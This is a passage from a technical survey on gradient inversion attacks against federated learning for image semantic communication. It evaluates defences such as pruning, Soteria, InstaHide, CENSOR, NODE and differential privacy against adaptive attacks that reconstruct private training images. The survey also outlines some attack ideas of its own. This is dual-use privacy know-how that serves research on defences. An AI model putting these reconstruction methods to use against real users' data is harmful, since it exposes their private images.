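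In a 2026 letter in *IEEE Wireless Communications Letters*, Zhao and colleagues propose model division multiple access as a defence against gradient inversion in federated semantic communication. Multiple access lets several users share a channel, usually by giving them different times, frequencies, positions in space or power levels. *Model division multiple access for semantic communications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that distinguishes users by their semantic models instead. Meng and colleagues credit it with using the radio spectrum more efficiently, a benefit separate from privacy.

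Whether this method hides training images depends on what the server can decode. An eavesdropper who lacks a party's model may be unable to separate that party's signal from the other parties' signals. But an honest-but-curious server that recovers each party's update before averaging can still run the same attack. A convincing test would run the attack on the updates the server decodes, with and without the defence.

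### What the parties upload

Three recent systems require parties to share different things. *Feature Reconstruction Aided Federated Learning for Image Semantic Communication* (Huh, Kim and Choi, 2025) presents FedSFR, which is designed for parties whose radio links vary in quality. *On Privacy-Preserving Image Transmission in Low-Altitude Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for drones, which may photograph private homes or sensitive industrial sites. The cross-domain system of Nguyen and colleagues is for users who hold different kinds of pictures.

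| System | What a party uploads | Designers' argument for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| FedSFR | Part of its model update, or latent vectors of public images | Private images stay local |
| Cross-domain system | Its whole model and an averaged feature vector | Images stay local, and averaging hides individual ones |
| Drone system | Its whole model | Images stay local |

Keeping images local removes the risk that someone steals a central collection, but it doesn't limit what the updates reveal. Li (2025), in *Federated Learning for Semantic Communication Based on CNNs*, also says that federated learning safeguards privacy effectively. *A secure and efficient distributed semantic communication system* reports a defence against attacks that try to corrupt the meaning of messages, not attacks that try to reconstruct training images.

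In the drone system, the images don't always stay on the device. If a device has too little computing power to train the model, a trusted edge server takes its data and does the training. The server then has the raw images, which could be exposed without a gradient attack.

### How FedSFR trains its model

FedSFR has 50 parties, of which 20 take part in each round:

1. Each of the 20 parties downloads the shared encoder and decoder and trains them on its own images.
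2. The ten parties with better radio links send the largest 40 per cent of the entries in each layer's update.
3. The other ten run public images through their newly trained encoders and send the latent vectors.
4. The server averages the partial updates and applies them to the shared model.
5. The server then trains this model to reproduce the latent vectors. It passes each vector through the simulated channel, the decoder and the encoder, and reduces the squared difference between the original vector and the result.

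A party doesn't discard the update entries it leaves out in step 2. It stores them and adds them to its next update, a technique called error feedback. If $u_t$ is the full update from the party's $t$-th round of training, $g_t$ is what it sends and $m_t$ is what it has stored, then

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + u_t - g_t$$

Starting from an empty store and adding up $T$ such rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u_t - m_T$$

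Everything the party has sent therefore equals the sum of its full updates minus whatever is still in the store, so entries left out of an upload are mostly just delayed. The delay makes it harder to attack any single upload, because the upload mixes new gradients with leftovers computed at older weights. But FedSFR empties a party's store when the party sends latent vectors, so the party's next partial update contains no leftovers.

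### Counting the unknowns

Huh and colleagues tested FedSFR on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional model of about 320,000 parameters. Each party holds 800 images and trains on them in batches of 16, making three passes over the data in 150 local steps. The following counts are for one party in one round.

| Quantity | Count |
|---|---|
| Update entries sent | 128,000 |
| Pixel values in one batch of 16 images | 49,152 |
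| Pixel values in all 800 images | 2,457,600 |
| Channel noise values drawn over three epochs | 614,400 |

The server would have to reconstruct images from the combined result of 150 steps, because it doesn't receive the gradient of any one batch. The party sends 2.6 entries for every pixel value in a batch, but all 800 images contribute to the result, and together they have 19 pixel values for every entry.

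Each party's data include 128 public images. If the server has copies of these, it needs to find only the other 672 of the 800 images, which still leaves about 16 unknown pixel values per entry.

The channel noise adds more unknowns, and it may be stronger than the stated signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB suggests. Huh and colleagues define this ratio using the noise in a single entry, so the total noise across all 256 entries would have 2.56 times the signal's power, which is a ratio of about −4 dB.

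The count also depends on what Huh and colleagues mean by an epoch. Their equations describe local iterations that each use one batch. If the three epochs are three such iterations, an update covers at most 48 images, or 147,456 pixel values. That is only slightly more than the number of entries sent, so the system would look far more exposed.

### What the count leaves open

With 19 unknowns per equation, many sets of images fit the same upload, so an attacker can't recover all 800 images exactly from the upload alone. But an attacker may have other knowledge, accept approximate images, or want only a few of them.

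Some images are also likely to be more exposed than others, a difference that a count treating every pixel value alike would miss. In DeepJSCC, the gradient grows with the reconstruction error, so an image that the model reproduces badly can contribute much more to the update than one it reproduces well. A single photograph in a collection of cartoons might be more exposed for this reason.

The 150 local steps do not necessarily prevent reconstruction. Xia and colleagues reconstructed images after 100 to 250 steps, but from 50 images instead of 800, and mostly with small untrained classifiers. Their results make an attack on a FedSFR party with few images plausible, but provide little evidence about an attack on a party with hundreds.

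Limits derived for existing attacks don't necessarily hold for new ones. Earlier researchers set upper bounds on how much of a batch closed-form attacks could recover, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi exceeded them by borrowing ideas from erasure-correcting codes, which restore missing pieces of a transmission. Their attack requires a gradient from a single local step, so it doesn't break FedSFR, but it is a reason not to treat the failure of current methods as permanent.

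Counting bits gives a firmer limit than counting equations. *Federated Learning Enhanced by Feature Reconstruction for Semantic Communication Module Updates* (Huh, Kim and Choi, 2025), a longer paper on FedSFR, uses a model of about 510,000 parameters. The party sends 20 per cent of the update entries, or 102,000. It rounds each pair of entries to one of 256 fixed points, which takes 8 bits per pair, or 408,000 bits in total. Identifying which entries the party sent takes up to about 368,000 more bits.

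The upload can therefore carry at most about 776,000 bits, while 800 uncompressed images take 19.7 million, so no attack could recover 800 arbitrary images exactly. But recognisable copies need far fewer bits. The trained system transmits each image as 256 symbols of 8 bits, or 2,048 bits, so the upload could hold about 380 images in that form. A gradient is unlikely to store images so efficiently, but the size of the upload doesn't rule out substantial leakage.

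A server can also collect uploads over many rounds. Training in the longer paper lasts 100 rounds, and ten of the 50 parties send partial updates in each round, so each party sends 20 updates on average. Those 20 updates contain about 2.04 million entries, close to the 2.46 million pixel values in the party's images. The entries are not all independent, because the same images produce similar gradients when the weights have changed little. Still, the single-round ratio of 19 to 1 overstates the protection over a whole training run.

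### What latent vectors of public images reveal

In FedSFR, parties with poor links in a given round send the encoder's output instead of gradients. If the images are private, this would be much worse than sending a gradient. *Diffusion-aided Task-oriented Semantic Communications with Model Inversion Attack* (2025) considers an attack in which an eavesdropper feeds their own images to a transmitter, records the signals that come out of the channel, and trains a network to turn such signals back into images. FedSFR's server already has the decoder, so it doesn't need to train a network to do this.

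In step 5, the server passes every latent vector through the decoder, which outputs an approximate copy of the original image. If the parties sent vectors of private images, even an honest server would reconstruct those images as part of its normal work.

Huh and colleagues avoid this by using public images. They also reject an earlier design, made for classifiers, in which parties send latent vectors with their labels. In a model that reproduces images, the original image takes the place of the label, so sending it would reveal the data.

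The vectors still depend indirectly on the private images, because the party trained its encoder on them before computing the vectors. Suppose the server has a public image $x$ and the party's local training changed the encoder weights by $\Delta\theta$. For a small change, the latent vector shifts by approximately

$$y_{\text{new}}(x) - y_{\text{old}}(x) \approx J(x)\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $J(x)$ is the table of rates at which each latent value changes with each encoder weight. The server can compute both $J(x)$ and $y_{\text{old}}(x)$ from the model it sent out, so each vector gives it 256 approximate equations about the private update.

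In the smaller model, 128 public images give 32,768 equations. If the encoder has about half of the 320,000 parameters, the server has roughly one equation for every five encoder weights and none for the decoder weights. It would then have to reconstruct the private images from this incomplete information about the update. The vectors therefore probably reveal less about individual private images than the 128,000 entries of a partial update do.

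The vectors of public images may reveal more about what kind of images a party has. Huh and colleagues found that FedSFR gave similar image quality whether the data were evenly or unevenly distributed among the parties. They infer that the vectors effectively convey characteristics of each party's private data. However, the public images were also unevenly distributed, so the vectors may only have conveyed which public images each party had. If those resemble the party's private images, the server can decode the vectors to learn what the party tends to photograph, without inverting a gradient.

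### Averages and domain labels

The cross-domain system shares more than FedSFR does. In each of 500 rounds, every party uploads its whole model and the average of its images' features. Nguyen and colleagues state that summarising and averaging ensure privacy, so a party can send the result safely.

How well an average hides an image depends on how many images it includes and what the attacker already knows. The parties have between 43 and 827 training images, and an attacker who knew the features of 42 images in the smallest collection could subtract them to find the features of the 43rd. A more realistic attacker could reject any set of dummy images whose average features differ from the reported average. GradInversion attacks classifiers in a similar way, using exact batch statistics. The check would be less strict here, because each party accumulates the average while its model is changing.

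The server also needs to know whether a party's images are photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches, because it averages the models within each of these domains before combining them. Nguyen and colleagues regard this information as general enough to share. An attacker can use it to choose which kind of generative model to use as a prior.

With the additional sharing and the new averaging rule together, average PSNR across the four domains rose modestly, from 27.74 dB with ordinary federated averaging to 28.24 dB, although quality on sketches fell.

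The party with 43 photographs is probably the most exposed. With batches of 16, one pass over its data takes three local steps, and it uploads the full result. An attack on this party would be a more informative test than one on a party with hundreds of images, because a failure would be harder to attribute to the amount of data.

### Patches in the drone system

Zhang and colleagues use a Swin Transformer, but its patch layer is too narrow for the exact reconstruction that some image transformers allow. A CIFAR-10 image is split into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each with 48 colour values, and the layer turns each patch into 32 numbers. The layer's weight gradient therefore has 1,536 entries, half as many as the image's 3,072 colour values.

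Trainable position vectors would not change this. The error signals for the 64 patches would have only 32 entries each, so they could not be linearly independent, and many different sets of patches would give the same gradient.

Gradient matching can still use the rest of the network. It worked on the two Swin classifiers that Valadi and colleagues adapted to CIFAR-10, but it used the gradient of a single training step. The drones train for whole epochs before uploading.

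The architecture also affects how many updates the parties have to share. Zhang and colleagues report that a federated DeepJSCC model with convolutional layers needed about 2,000 epochs to converge, compared with 60 for their transformer. If both models trained for the same number of epochs per round, each party would send the server about 33 times as many updates for the convolutional model.

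## Do noisy, pruned or quantised gradients stop the attack?

A party could try to hide its images by adding noise to its gradient or dropping the smaller entries before uploading it. Parties in FedSFR already drop the smaller entries to save bandwidth. Researchers have proposed such defences since 2019, and later attacks have defeated many of them. The tests used classifiers, so any conclusion about DeepJSCC is an inference.

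### The 2019 tests

Zhu and colleagues tested their own attack against three changes to the gradients: adding random noise to every entry, storing each entry with fewer bits (quantisation), and setting the smallest entries to zero (pruning). The table shows how noise and quantisation affected a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Change to the gradient | Accuracy | Stopped the 2019 attack |
|---|---|---|
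| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, $10^{-4}$ | 75.6% | No |
| Gaussian noise, $10^{-3}$ | 73.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, $10^{-2}$ | 45.3% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, $10^{-1}$ | 1% or less | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.1% | No |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

Gaussian noise stopped the attack only at levels that ruined the classifier's accuracy, and Laplacian noise had almost the same effect. Zhu and colleagues describe the noise levels as variances in one place and as a scale in another, so $10^{-2}$ could mean a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.01.

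The two kinds of quantisation probably differ in effect because they treat small gradient entries differently. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps two or three significant digits over a wide range of sizes, although one of the two formats Zhu and colleagues tried loses digits below about 0.00006 and rounds the very smallest values to zero. A typical 8-bit scheme spaces 256 levels evenly over the whole range, so it rounds many small entries to zero.

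Pruning looked much more promising. Removing up to 10 per cent of the gradient entries had almost no effect on the attack, removing 20 per cent left visible flaws in the reconstructed images, and removing more made them unrecognisable. Earlier work on compression had removed over 99 per cent of entries without losing accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that pruning was a practical defence. But those compression methods preserve accuracy by compensating for what they remove. If a party compensates using error feedback, as in FedSFR, it uploads much of the missing information later.

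### How attackers adapt

An attack can fail on an altered gradient because the attacker is matching the wrong numbers. Suppose the true gradient is $(0.9, 0.1, -0.7, -0.2)$ and the party prunes the two entries smallest in magnitude, sending $(0.9, 0, -0.7, 0)$. The true image's gradient has a squared distance of 0.05 from this upload, so a wrong image could appear to fit better. But the attacker can tell from the zeros which entries the party removed. If the attacker matches only the other two, the true image fits perfectly.

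More generally, an attacker who knows the defence $T$ can apply it to the dummy gradient as well:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; \lVert T(\nabla W') - T(\nabla W) \rVert^2$$

The attacker can often work out the settings of $T$ from the upload. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CENSOR* that the share of zeros reveals the pruning rate. If the party clips its gradients, shortening any that exceed a maximum length, the length of each layer's gradient reveals that maximum.

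Rounding is harder to imitate because a rounded number stays constant and then jumps, which gives the search no slope to follow. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* solves this with a smooth substitute. In its most extreme test, parties send only the sign of each entry, which takes one bit. The attack compares these signs with the hyperbolic tangent of the dummy gradient, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

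$$\min \; \lVert \tanh(\nabla W') - \mathrm{sign}(\nabla W) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructions had low contrast because the signs carry no magnitudes, but ordinary contrast enhancement corrected much of this. The average SSIM was only 0.37, yet the main objects and the background layout were recognisable.

An attacker can't reproduce random noise in this way. But a gradient usually has far more entries than an image has pixels, so independent errors partly cancel when the attacker fits one image to all the entries. A prior on the image also helps the attacker.

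The same attack, which searches over shrunken images and then sharpens them, also worked on updates compressed to three bits per entry and on updates that kept only the largest 5 per cent of entries. In both cases, the reconstructions resembled the private photographs. The evidence is mostly pictures, and the sharpening network was trained on similar photographs. However, the network produced nothing recognisable from the output of an ordinary pixel search, so it could not have generated the pictures on its own.

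The attack also recovered most of the structure when a party clipped each example's gradient and added noise of equal power. With a hundred times as much noise, some structure remained visible, although the classifier's accuracy dropped severely.

A variant of the attack uses a GAN to find a realistic image close to a poor reconstruction. On four photographs, this lowered PSNR from between 21 and 22 dB to between 14 and 15 dB, but the images revealed more about what the photographs showed. An image-tagging network gave each original and its reconstruction a list of tags, such as "snow" or "mailbox". The share of tags in common rose from 25–43 per cent to 58–63 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for other images of the same class. The variant didn't reveal who was in photographs of faces. A defence that lowers PSNR may therefore still fail to hide the subject of a picture.

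### Pruning against a stronger attack

Pruning gradients at the 2019 threshold did not stop a better attack. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested pruning on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used Geiping and colleagues' attack and gave the attacker the labels and the exact batch-normalisation statistics. The table gives the average LPIPS over 50 images, where a higher score means better protection.

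| Entries removed | Accuracy | LPIPS, one image | LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The images were still recognisable after 90 per cent of the gradient entries were removed. Huang and colleagues conclude that protection may require removing 99.9 per cent, which lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. Some images can also be reconstructed much more accurately than average. With 90 per cent removed and one image per gradient, the average LPIPS was 0.35, but the best reconstruction was much closer to its original, at 0.14.

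FedSFR parties leave out 60 to 80 per cent of their entries. If DeepJSCC behaves like this classifier, pruning that much adds little protection. FedSFR's many local steps and large local collections probably protect the data more.

Huang and colleagues found that keeping batch-normalisation statistics private during training is a less demanding precaution. Without the exact statistics, their attack no longer produced a recognisable reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph, and its reconstructions of small images lost some detail. This only helps models with batch-normalisation layers.

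### Soteria alters one layer

Soteria, a defence from 2021, changes the features that enter one fully connected layer. The party looks for a small change that would push an attacker's reconstruction as far as possible from the private image $x$:

$$\max_{r'} \; \lVert x - x' \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r - r' \rVert_0 \le \rho$$

Here $r$ is the list of original features, $r'$ is the altered list, and $x'$ is the image that an attacker would reconstruct from $r'$. $\lVert r - r' \rVert_0$ counts the features that differ, and $\rho$ is the largest count the party allows. In effect, the party prunes the gradient of that one layer.

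In early tests, Soteria stopped both the 2019 attack and Geiping and colleagues' attack without preventing the model from converging. But it alters only one layer's gradient. Balunović and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can therefore ignore that layer and match the gradients of the others.

The attack in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* skipped this step and matched the protected gradient directly. At an 80 per cent pruning rate, Soteria's strongest setting, its reconstructions were close to the originals apart from some artefacts. A purely convolutional DeepJSCC model has no fully connected layer for Soteria to protect.

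### MixUp and InstaHide blend the images

A party can also alter its images before computing the gradient. MixUp trains the model on weighted blends of several images and of their labels. InstaHide also flips the sign of each pixel at random:

$$\tilde x = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and $\sigma$ is a list of random signs, one per pixel, that multiplies the blend entry by entry. The result looks like static to a person, but classifiers can still learn from it. In InstaHide's original tests, accuracy fell by less than 6 percentage points.

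An attacker who inverts the gradient recovers only the blend $\tilde x$ and still has to separate the images in it. This is possible because training uses each private image in many different blends. If the attacker knows the weights and which images went into each blend, every blend gives one linear equation per pixel. InstaHide's flips hide the sign of each blended pixel but not its absolute value.

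According to Huang and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and others broke InstaHide in 2020 for a small collection of images. They trained a network to recognise when two encoded images shared a private image, used it to group the encodings, and then solved for the originals. They had the encoded images, whereas a federated server has only gradients.

Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two attacks. They first recovered the encoded images from gradients collected over 20 epochs, then separated them. They told the attacker which images each blend contained and in what proportions, information a real attacker would have to estimate. They also applied the smoothness penalty to absolute pixel values, because InstaHide's flips make neighbouring pixels differ in sign. The table uses the same classifier and scores as the pruning test, with four images per blend.

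| Defence | Accuracy | LPIPS, one image | LPIPS, batch of 16 | LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| MixUp | 92.3% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| InstaHide | 90.0% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| InstaHide and 90% pruning | 86.1% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

MixUp left the images easy to recognise. In batches of 16, the attacker did better against MixUp than against no defence, probably because it had gradients from 20 epochs instead of one. InstaHide left only vague structures in batches of 32, and adding pruning made the images almost unrecognisable. The combination protected the images against an attacker with much extra information, but the attack's first stage relied on the 2020 search, which later attacks have improved on.

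InstaHide also makes an attack slower. Huang and colleagues estimate that recovering one image from a party with 5,000 images would take about 934 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 15 minutes without a defence. But those 934 hours would recover all 5,000 images, which by their figures would take about 10 hours without a defence, so recovering the whole collection takes about 95 times as long with InstaHide. The factor grows with the size of the collection, reaching several thousand for 500,000 images.

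This approach is a poor fit for DeepJSCC. A classifier can learn from a blended image because the blended label shows which classes are in it. If DeepJSCC used the encoded image as its target, it would learn to transmit images that look like static. If it used the original image, an attacker who recovered the target would have the private image.

### When a defence helps the attacker

Some defences can make reconstructions better. Zhang and colleagues attacked an untrained ResNet-18 with one image per gradient, using five attacks on three image collections. Pruning raised the PSNR of the reconstructions in 8 of the 15 combinations. The table gives some of the results in decibels, including those for CENSOR, the defence they propose.

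| Attack and images | No defence | Pruning | CENSOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues, ImageNet | 17.8 | 19.4 | 12.5 |
| Jeon and colleagues, ImageNet | 18.5 | 20.5 | 12.3 |
| Jeon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 11.0 |
| GradInversion, CIFAR-10 | 17.2 | 23.8 | 10.9 |
| Geiping and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 10.3 |

Noise also raised GradInversion's PSNR on CIFAR-10 from 17.2 to 22.2 dB. On photographs of faces, Soteria raised the PSNR of Jeon and colleagues' attack from 18.7 to 20.6 dB.

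Each figure is an average over only ten images, and each attack kept the best of four runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger improvements from pruning may occur because FedLeak works better when it matches only the largest gradient entries, and a party that prunes its smallest entries makes a similar selection for the attacker.

### CENSOR sends a perpendicular gradient

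CENSOR replaces the gradient with a random one at right angles to it. For each layer with true gradient $g$, the party:

1. Draws a random list of numbers $r$ of the same size.
2. Removes the part of $r$ that points along $g$, which leaves $r - \frac{\langle r, g\rangle}{\langle g, g\rangle}\, g$.
3. Rescales the result to the length of $g$.

The party repeats this 20 times, tries each candidate on the model, and sends the one that gives the lowest loss.

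With CENSOR, the reconstructions of ImageNet photographs, faces and CIFAR-10 images looked like noise or bore no useful resemblance to the originals. In a federated test with 100 parties, accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached about 86 per cent with or without the defence. There are reasons to doubt that CENSOR can protect images this well without reducing accuracy.

To a first approximation, moving the weights at right angles to the gradient doesn't change the loss. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, prove that such a step cannot reduce a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the proof doesn't show that CENSOR fails on them. Ren and Zhang also report an error in CENSOR's defence function that leaves the protected gradient pointing partly along the true one. When they corrected it, they found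 that training might no longer succeed. They give no figures for this and propose a competing defence, so an independent test would be useful.

CENSOR's published pseudocode starts with the true gradient as its best choice and replaces it only if a candidate lowers the loss. If none of the 20 candidates does, the party sends its true gradient unprotected. This might explain why attackers recovered some meaningful images when Zhang and colleagues tried one or five candidates, but none when they tried 10 or 20.

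Zhang and colleagues tested CENSOR against an attacker who knew the defence. The attacker generated perpendicular gradients the same way CENSOR does and averaged them to reduce the effect of the randomness. PSNR hardly changed, from 13.3 to 13.4 dB on ImageNet and from 9.9 to 9.8 dB on faces.

That test doesn't cover an attacker with a list of suspected images, a threat that Zhang and colleagues use to criticise earlier defences. For each suspected image, the attacker can compute the gradient and check whether it is perpendicular to the upload in every layer. The true image's gradient is perpendicular up to rounding error, while almost any other image's would be off by a small but measurable amount. CENSOR's exact rule therefore lets the attacker confirm a guess, at least when a party sends the gradient of one image.

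### NODE keeps part of the true direction

Ren and Zhang's defence, NODE, also adds noise at right angles to the gradient, but it keeps the gradient itself. The party chooses the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between the true gradient and the one it sends. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the noise is about five times as long as the gradient, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ about ten times. The noise shrinks as the gradient shrinks, whereas noise of a fixed size overwhelms the small gradients late in training.

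The table compares NODE with other defences on CIFAR-10. CI-Net is a recent attack that uses an image-generating network. The last two columns give the SSIM of the reconstructions, where lower means better protection.

| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, Geiping and colleagues | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning, 90% | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
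| Clipping and fixed noise | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Random gradient dropout, 30% | 87.8% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 89.3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Pruning seems to stop the 2020 attack almost completely but barely hinders CI-Net, so a defence tested only on the older attack could look far safer than it is. On chest X-rays, CI-Net reached an SSIM of 0.96 with Soteria and 0.95 without any defence. NODE at $\alpha = 0.1$ reduced the SSIM to 0.06 and accuracy from 91.2 to 89.3 per cent.

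Ren and Zhang prove that NODE can reach the same final loss as ordinary training if the loss is strongly convex. Their theorem limits the learning rate in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the largest learning rate it covers is a hundredth of the one without noise. The experiments show that training can work outside the theorem's assumptions, but the proof doesn't show that the noise has no drawbacks.

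The five attacks in the main experiments are standard ones, and a more informed attacker might do better. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, while a small photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so most of the noise points in directions that no small change to the image could imitate. The part that can mislead an ideal attacker is roughly $\sqrt{3072/11{,}000{,}000}$, or 1.7 per cent, of the noise's length. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise is ten times as long as the true gradient, so this part is about 17 per cent of the gradient's length. An error of that size could still spoil pixels that barely affect the gradient.

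NODE also keeps the angle exact, so an attacker can test suspected images by checking which one's gradient makes the right angle with the upload. This undermines Ren and Zhang's claim that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as ordinary noisy training. For a given gradient, every vector NODE can send has the same length and makes the same angle with that gradient. Changing one record generally changes the gradient, and the two sets of possible uploads then almost never overlap. Someone who could compute both gradients could therefore tell which one produced the upload, which differential privacy is meant to prevent.

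### Two ways to change what parties upload

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning for Edge Computing with Gradient Leakage Defense*, combine quantisation with noise. They use subtractive dithering, in which a device adds a random offset to a number before rounding it and the server subtracts the same offset from the result. If the number is 0.3 and the offset is 0.4, the device rounds 0.7 to 1 and the server gets 0.6. The offsets make the rounding error behave like random noise, which Yang and colleagues shape to be Gaussian. Each device assesses its own privacy risk, and the server adjusts the weight of each update to allow for the noise. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report strong protection and competitive accuracy with less than half the communication.

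HyperFL++, described in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), changes the model instead of the gradient. It splits each party's classifier into a feature extractor and a final classification layer. A second network, the hypernetwork, generates the feature extractor's weights from a short list of numbers. Parties upload only the hypernetwork and keep the list and the final layer private.

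In tests of Geiping and colleagues' attack on single images, the defence reduced PSNR from 32.6 dB with ordinary federated averaging to 8.9 dB on handwritten characters, and from 16.2 to 8.3 dB on CIFAR-10. With the defence, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 70.0 to 71.8 per cent with 20 parties and fell from 76.2 to 74.8 per cent with 100. These accuracy figures don't isolate the defence's effect, because each party's own final layer also adapts the model to its data.

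Guo and colleagues argue that inverting the hypernetwork is practically impossible because the server lacks the final layer and the private list. They did not test an attack designed for the system, and its structure reveals more than this argument suggests. If the hypernetwork's hidden layer outputs the list $a$ and its last layer multiplies $a$ by a matrix $\Phi$ to give the feature extractor's weights $\theta = \Phi^\top a$, then

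$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Phi} = a \left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}$$

Each non-zero row of this gradient is a multiple of the feature extractor's ordinary gradient. After a single local step, the server could read that gradient's direction from any such row and find $a$ up to scale by comparing the rows. HyperFL++ replaces $\Phi$ with two smaller matrices to save bandwidth, so the server receives only certain combinations of the gradient's entries. This compression may protect the data more than the hypernetwork does. The attacker would still have to guess the private final layer.

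This design would be hard to use in DeepJSCC. If each party kept its own final decoder layers, one party's receiver might be unable to decode another party's images, as with Pannacci and colleagues' separately trained models.

### From classification accuracy to image quality

The accuracy losses measured for classifiers may not carry over to DeepJSCC. A classifier's answer changes only when a different class gets the highest score. If the correct class scores 5 and the next scores 3, a defence that shifts each score by less than 1 does not change the answer. PSNR is calculated from the errors in all the pixels, so even small added errors can lower it. A DeepJSCC model with a PSNR of 35 dB has a mean squared error of about 0.0003. If a defence adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the pixels, PSNR falls to 33.8 dB, although most viewers would hardly notice.

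Noise could also reduce performance less for DeepJSCC. In the 2019 tests, one step up in noise cut classification accuracy from 73 to 45 per cent, but DeepJSCC's image quality might decline more gradually. A user might accept a 2 dB loss in image quality more readily than a classifier that is wrong more than half the time.

DeepJSCC's gradients shrink as its reconstructions improve, so noise of a fixed size would do the most harm late in training, when the model is learning fine detail. Noise that scales with the gradient, as in NODE, would avoid some of this damage, but it would become weaker in absolute terms as the gradients shrink. A fair test on DeepJSCC would compare the PSNR of the receiver's images with the quality of the attacker's reconstructions at the same defence setting, using an attack adapted to the defence.

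## What do differential privacy and secure aggregation guarantee, and what do they cost?

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against a better one, as pruning and Soteria did. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about one record, whatever method they use. Secure aggregation hides each party's update inside a sum, but the sum can still leak information about the training data.

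### The definition

Take two collections of training data, $X$ and $X'$, that differ in one record, and a randomised procedure $M$ that turns a collection into an upload. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $A$ of possible uploads,

$$P[M(X) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(X') \in A] + \delta$$

The small number $\delta$ allows for rare failures of the guarantee. If $\delta$ is zero, one record can raise the probability of any upload by at most 11 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and by a factor of at most 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, advise an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 and a $\delta$ no larger than one divided by the number of records to protect against membership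 inference.

No computation an attacker runs on the upload can weaken this guarantee, so it also covers future attacks. But it protects single records, such as the individual scans in Ziller and colleagues' hospital study, and doesn't hide what a party's images have in common.

### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each training step as follows:

1. Form a batch by including each training example with probability $q$.
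2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shorten it to length $C$ if it is longer.
3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry.
4. Update the weights with the result.

Without the clipping in step 2, one unusual image could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be guaranteed to hide it. In DeepJSCC, clipping shortens the gradients of badly reproduced images most, so the model learns less from them.

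Every step reveals a little more, so the party has to keep a running total. Hayes and colleagues give the approximation

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

for $T$ steps. A party with 800 images and batches of about 16 has $q = 0.02$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, 3,000 steps give an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.7, and four times as many steps would double it. Practical software uses more precise calculations.

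A party has to add noise before it uploads anything to be protected from an honest-but-curious server. Noise that the server adds later protects only against people who see the averaged model.

Strong privacy is hardest for parties with little data. Suppose a party uploads the gradient of a single image once, from a model with 320,000 parameters. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the usual formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about $4.8C$ per entry. The full noise vector is then about 2,700 times as long as the gradient. With more images, the sum of their gradients can grow while the noise level stays the same.

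### From epsilon to the chance of reconstruction

Let $\kappa$ be the probability that an attacker guesses the private record correctly without seeing any upload. If training is differentially private with $\delta = 0$, the probability of success after seeing the uploads is at most

$$\kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

To prove this, we first consider what happens if the party leaves the record out of training. The uploads then contain no information about it, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most $\kappa$. Adding the record multiplies the probability of any outcome, including a correct guess, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

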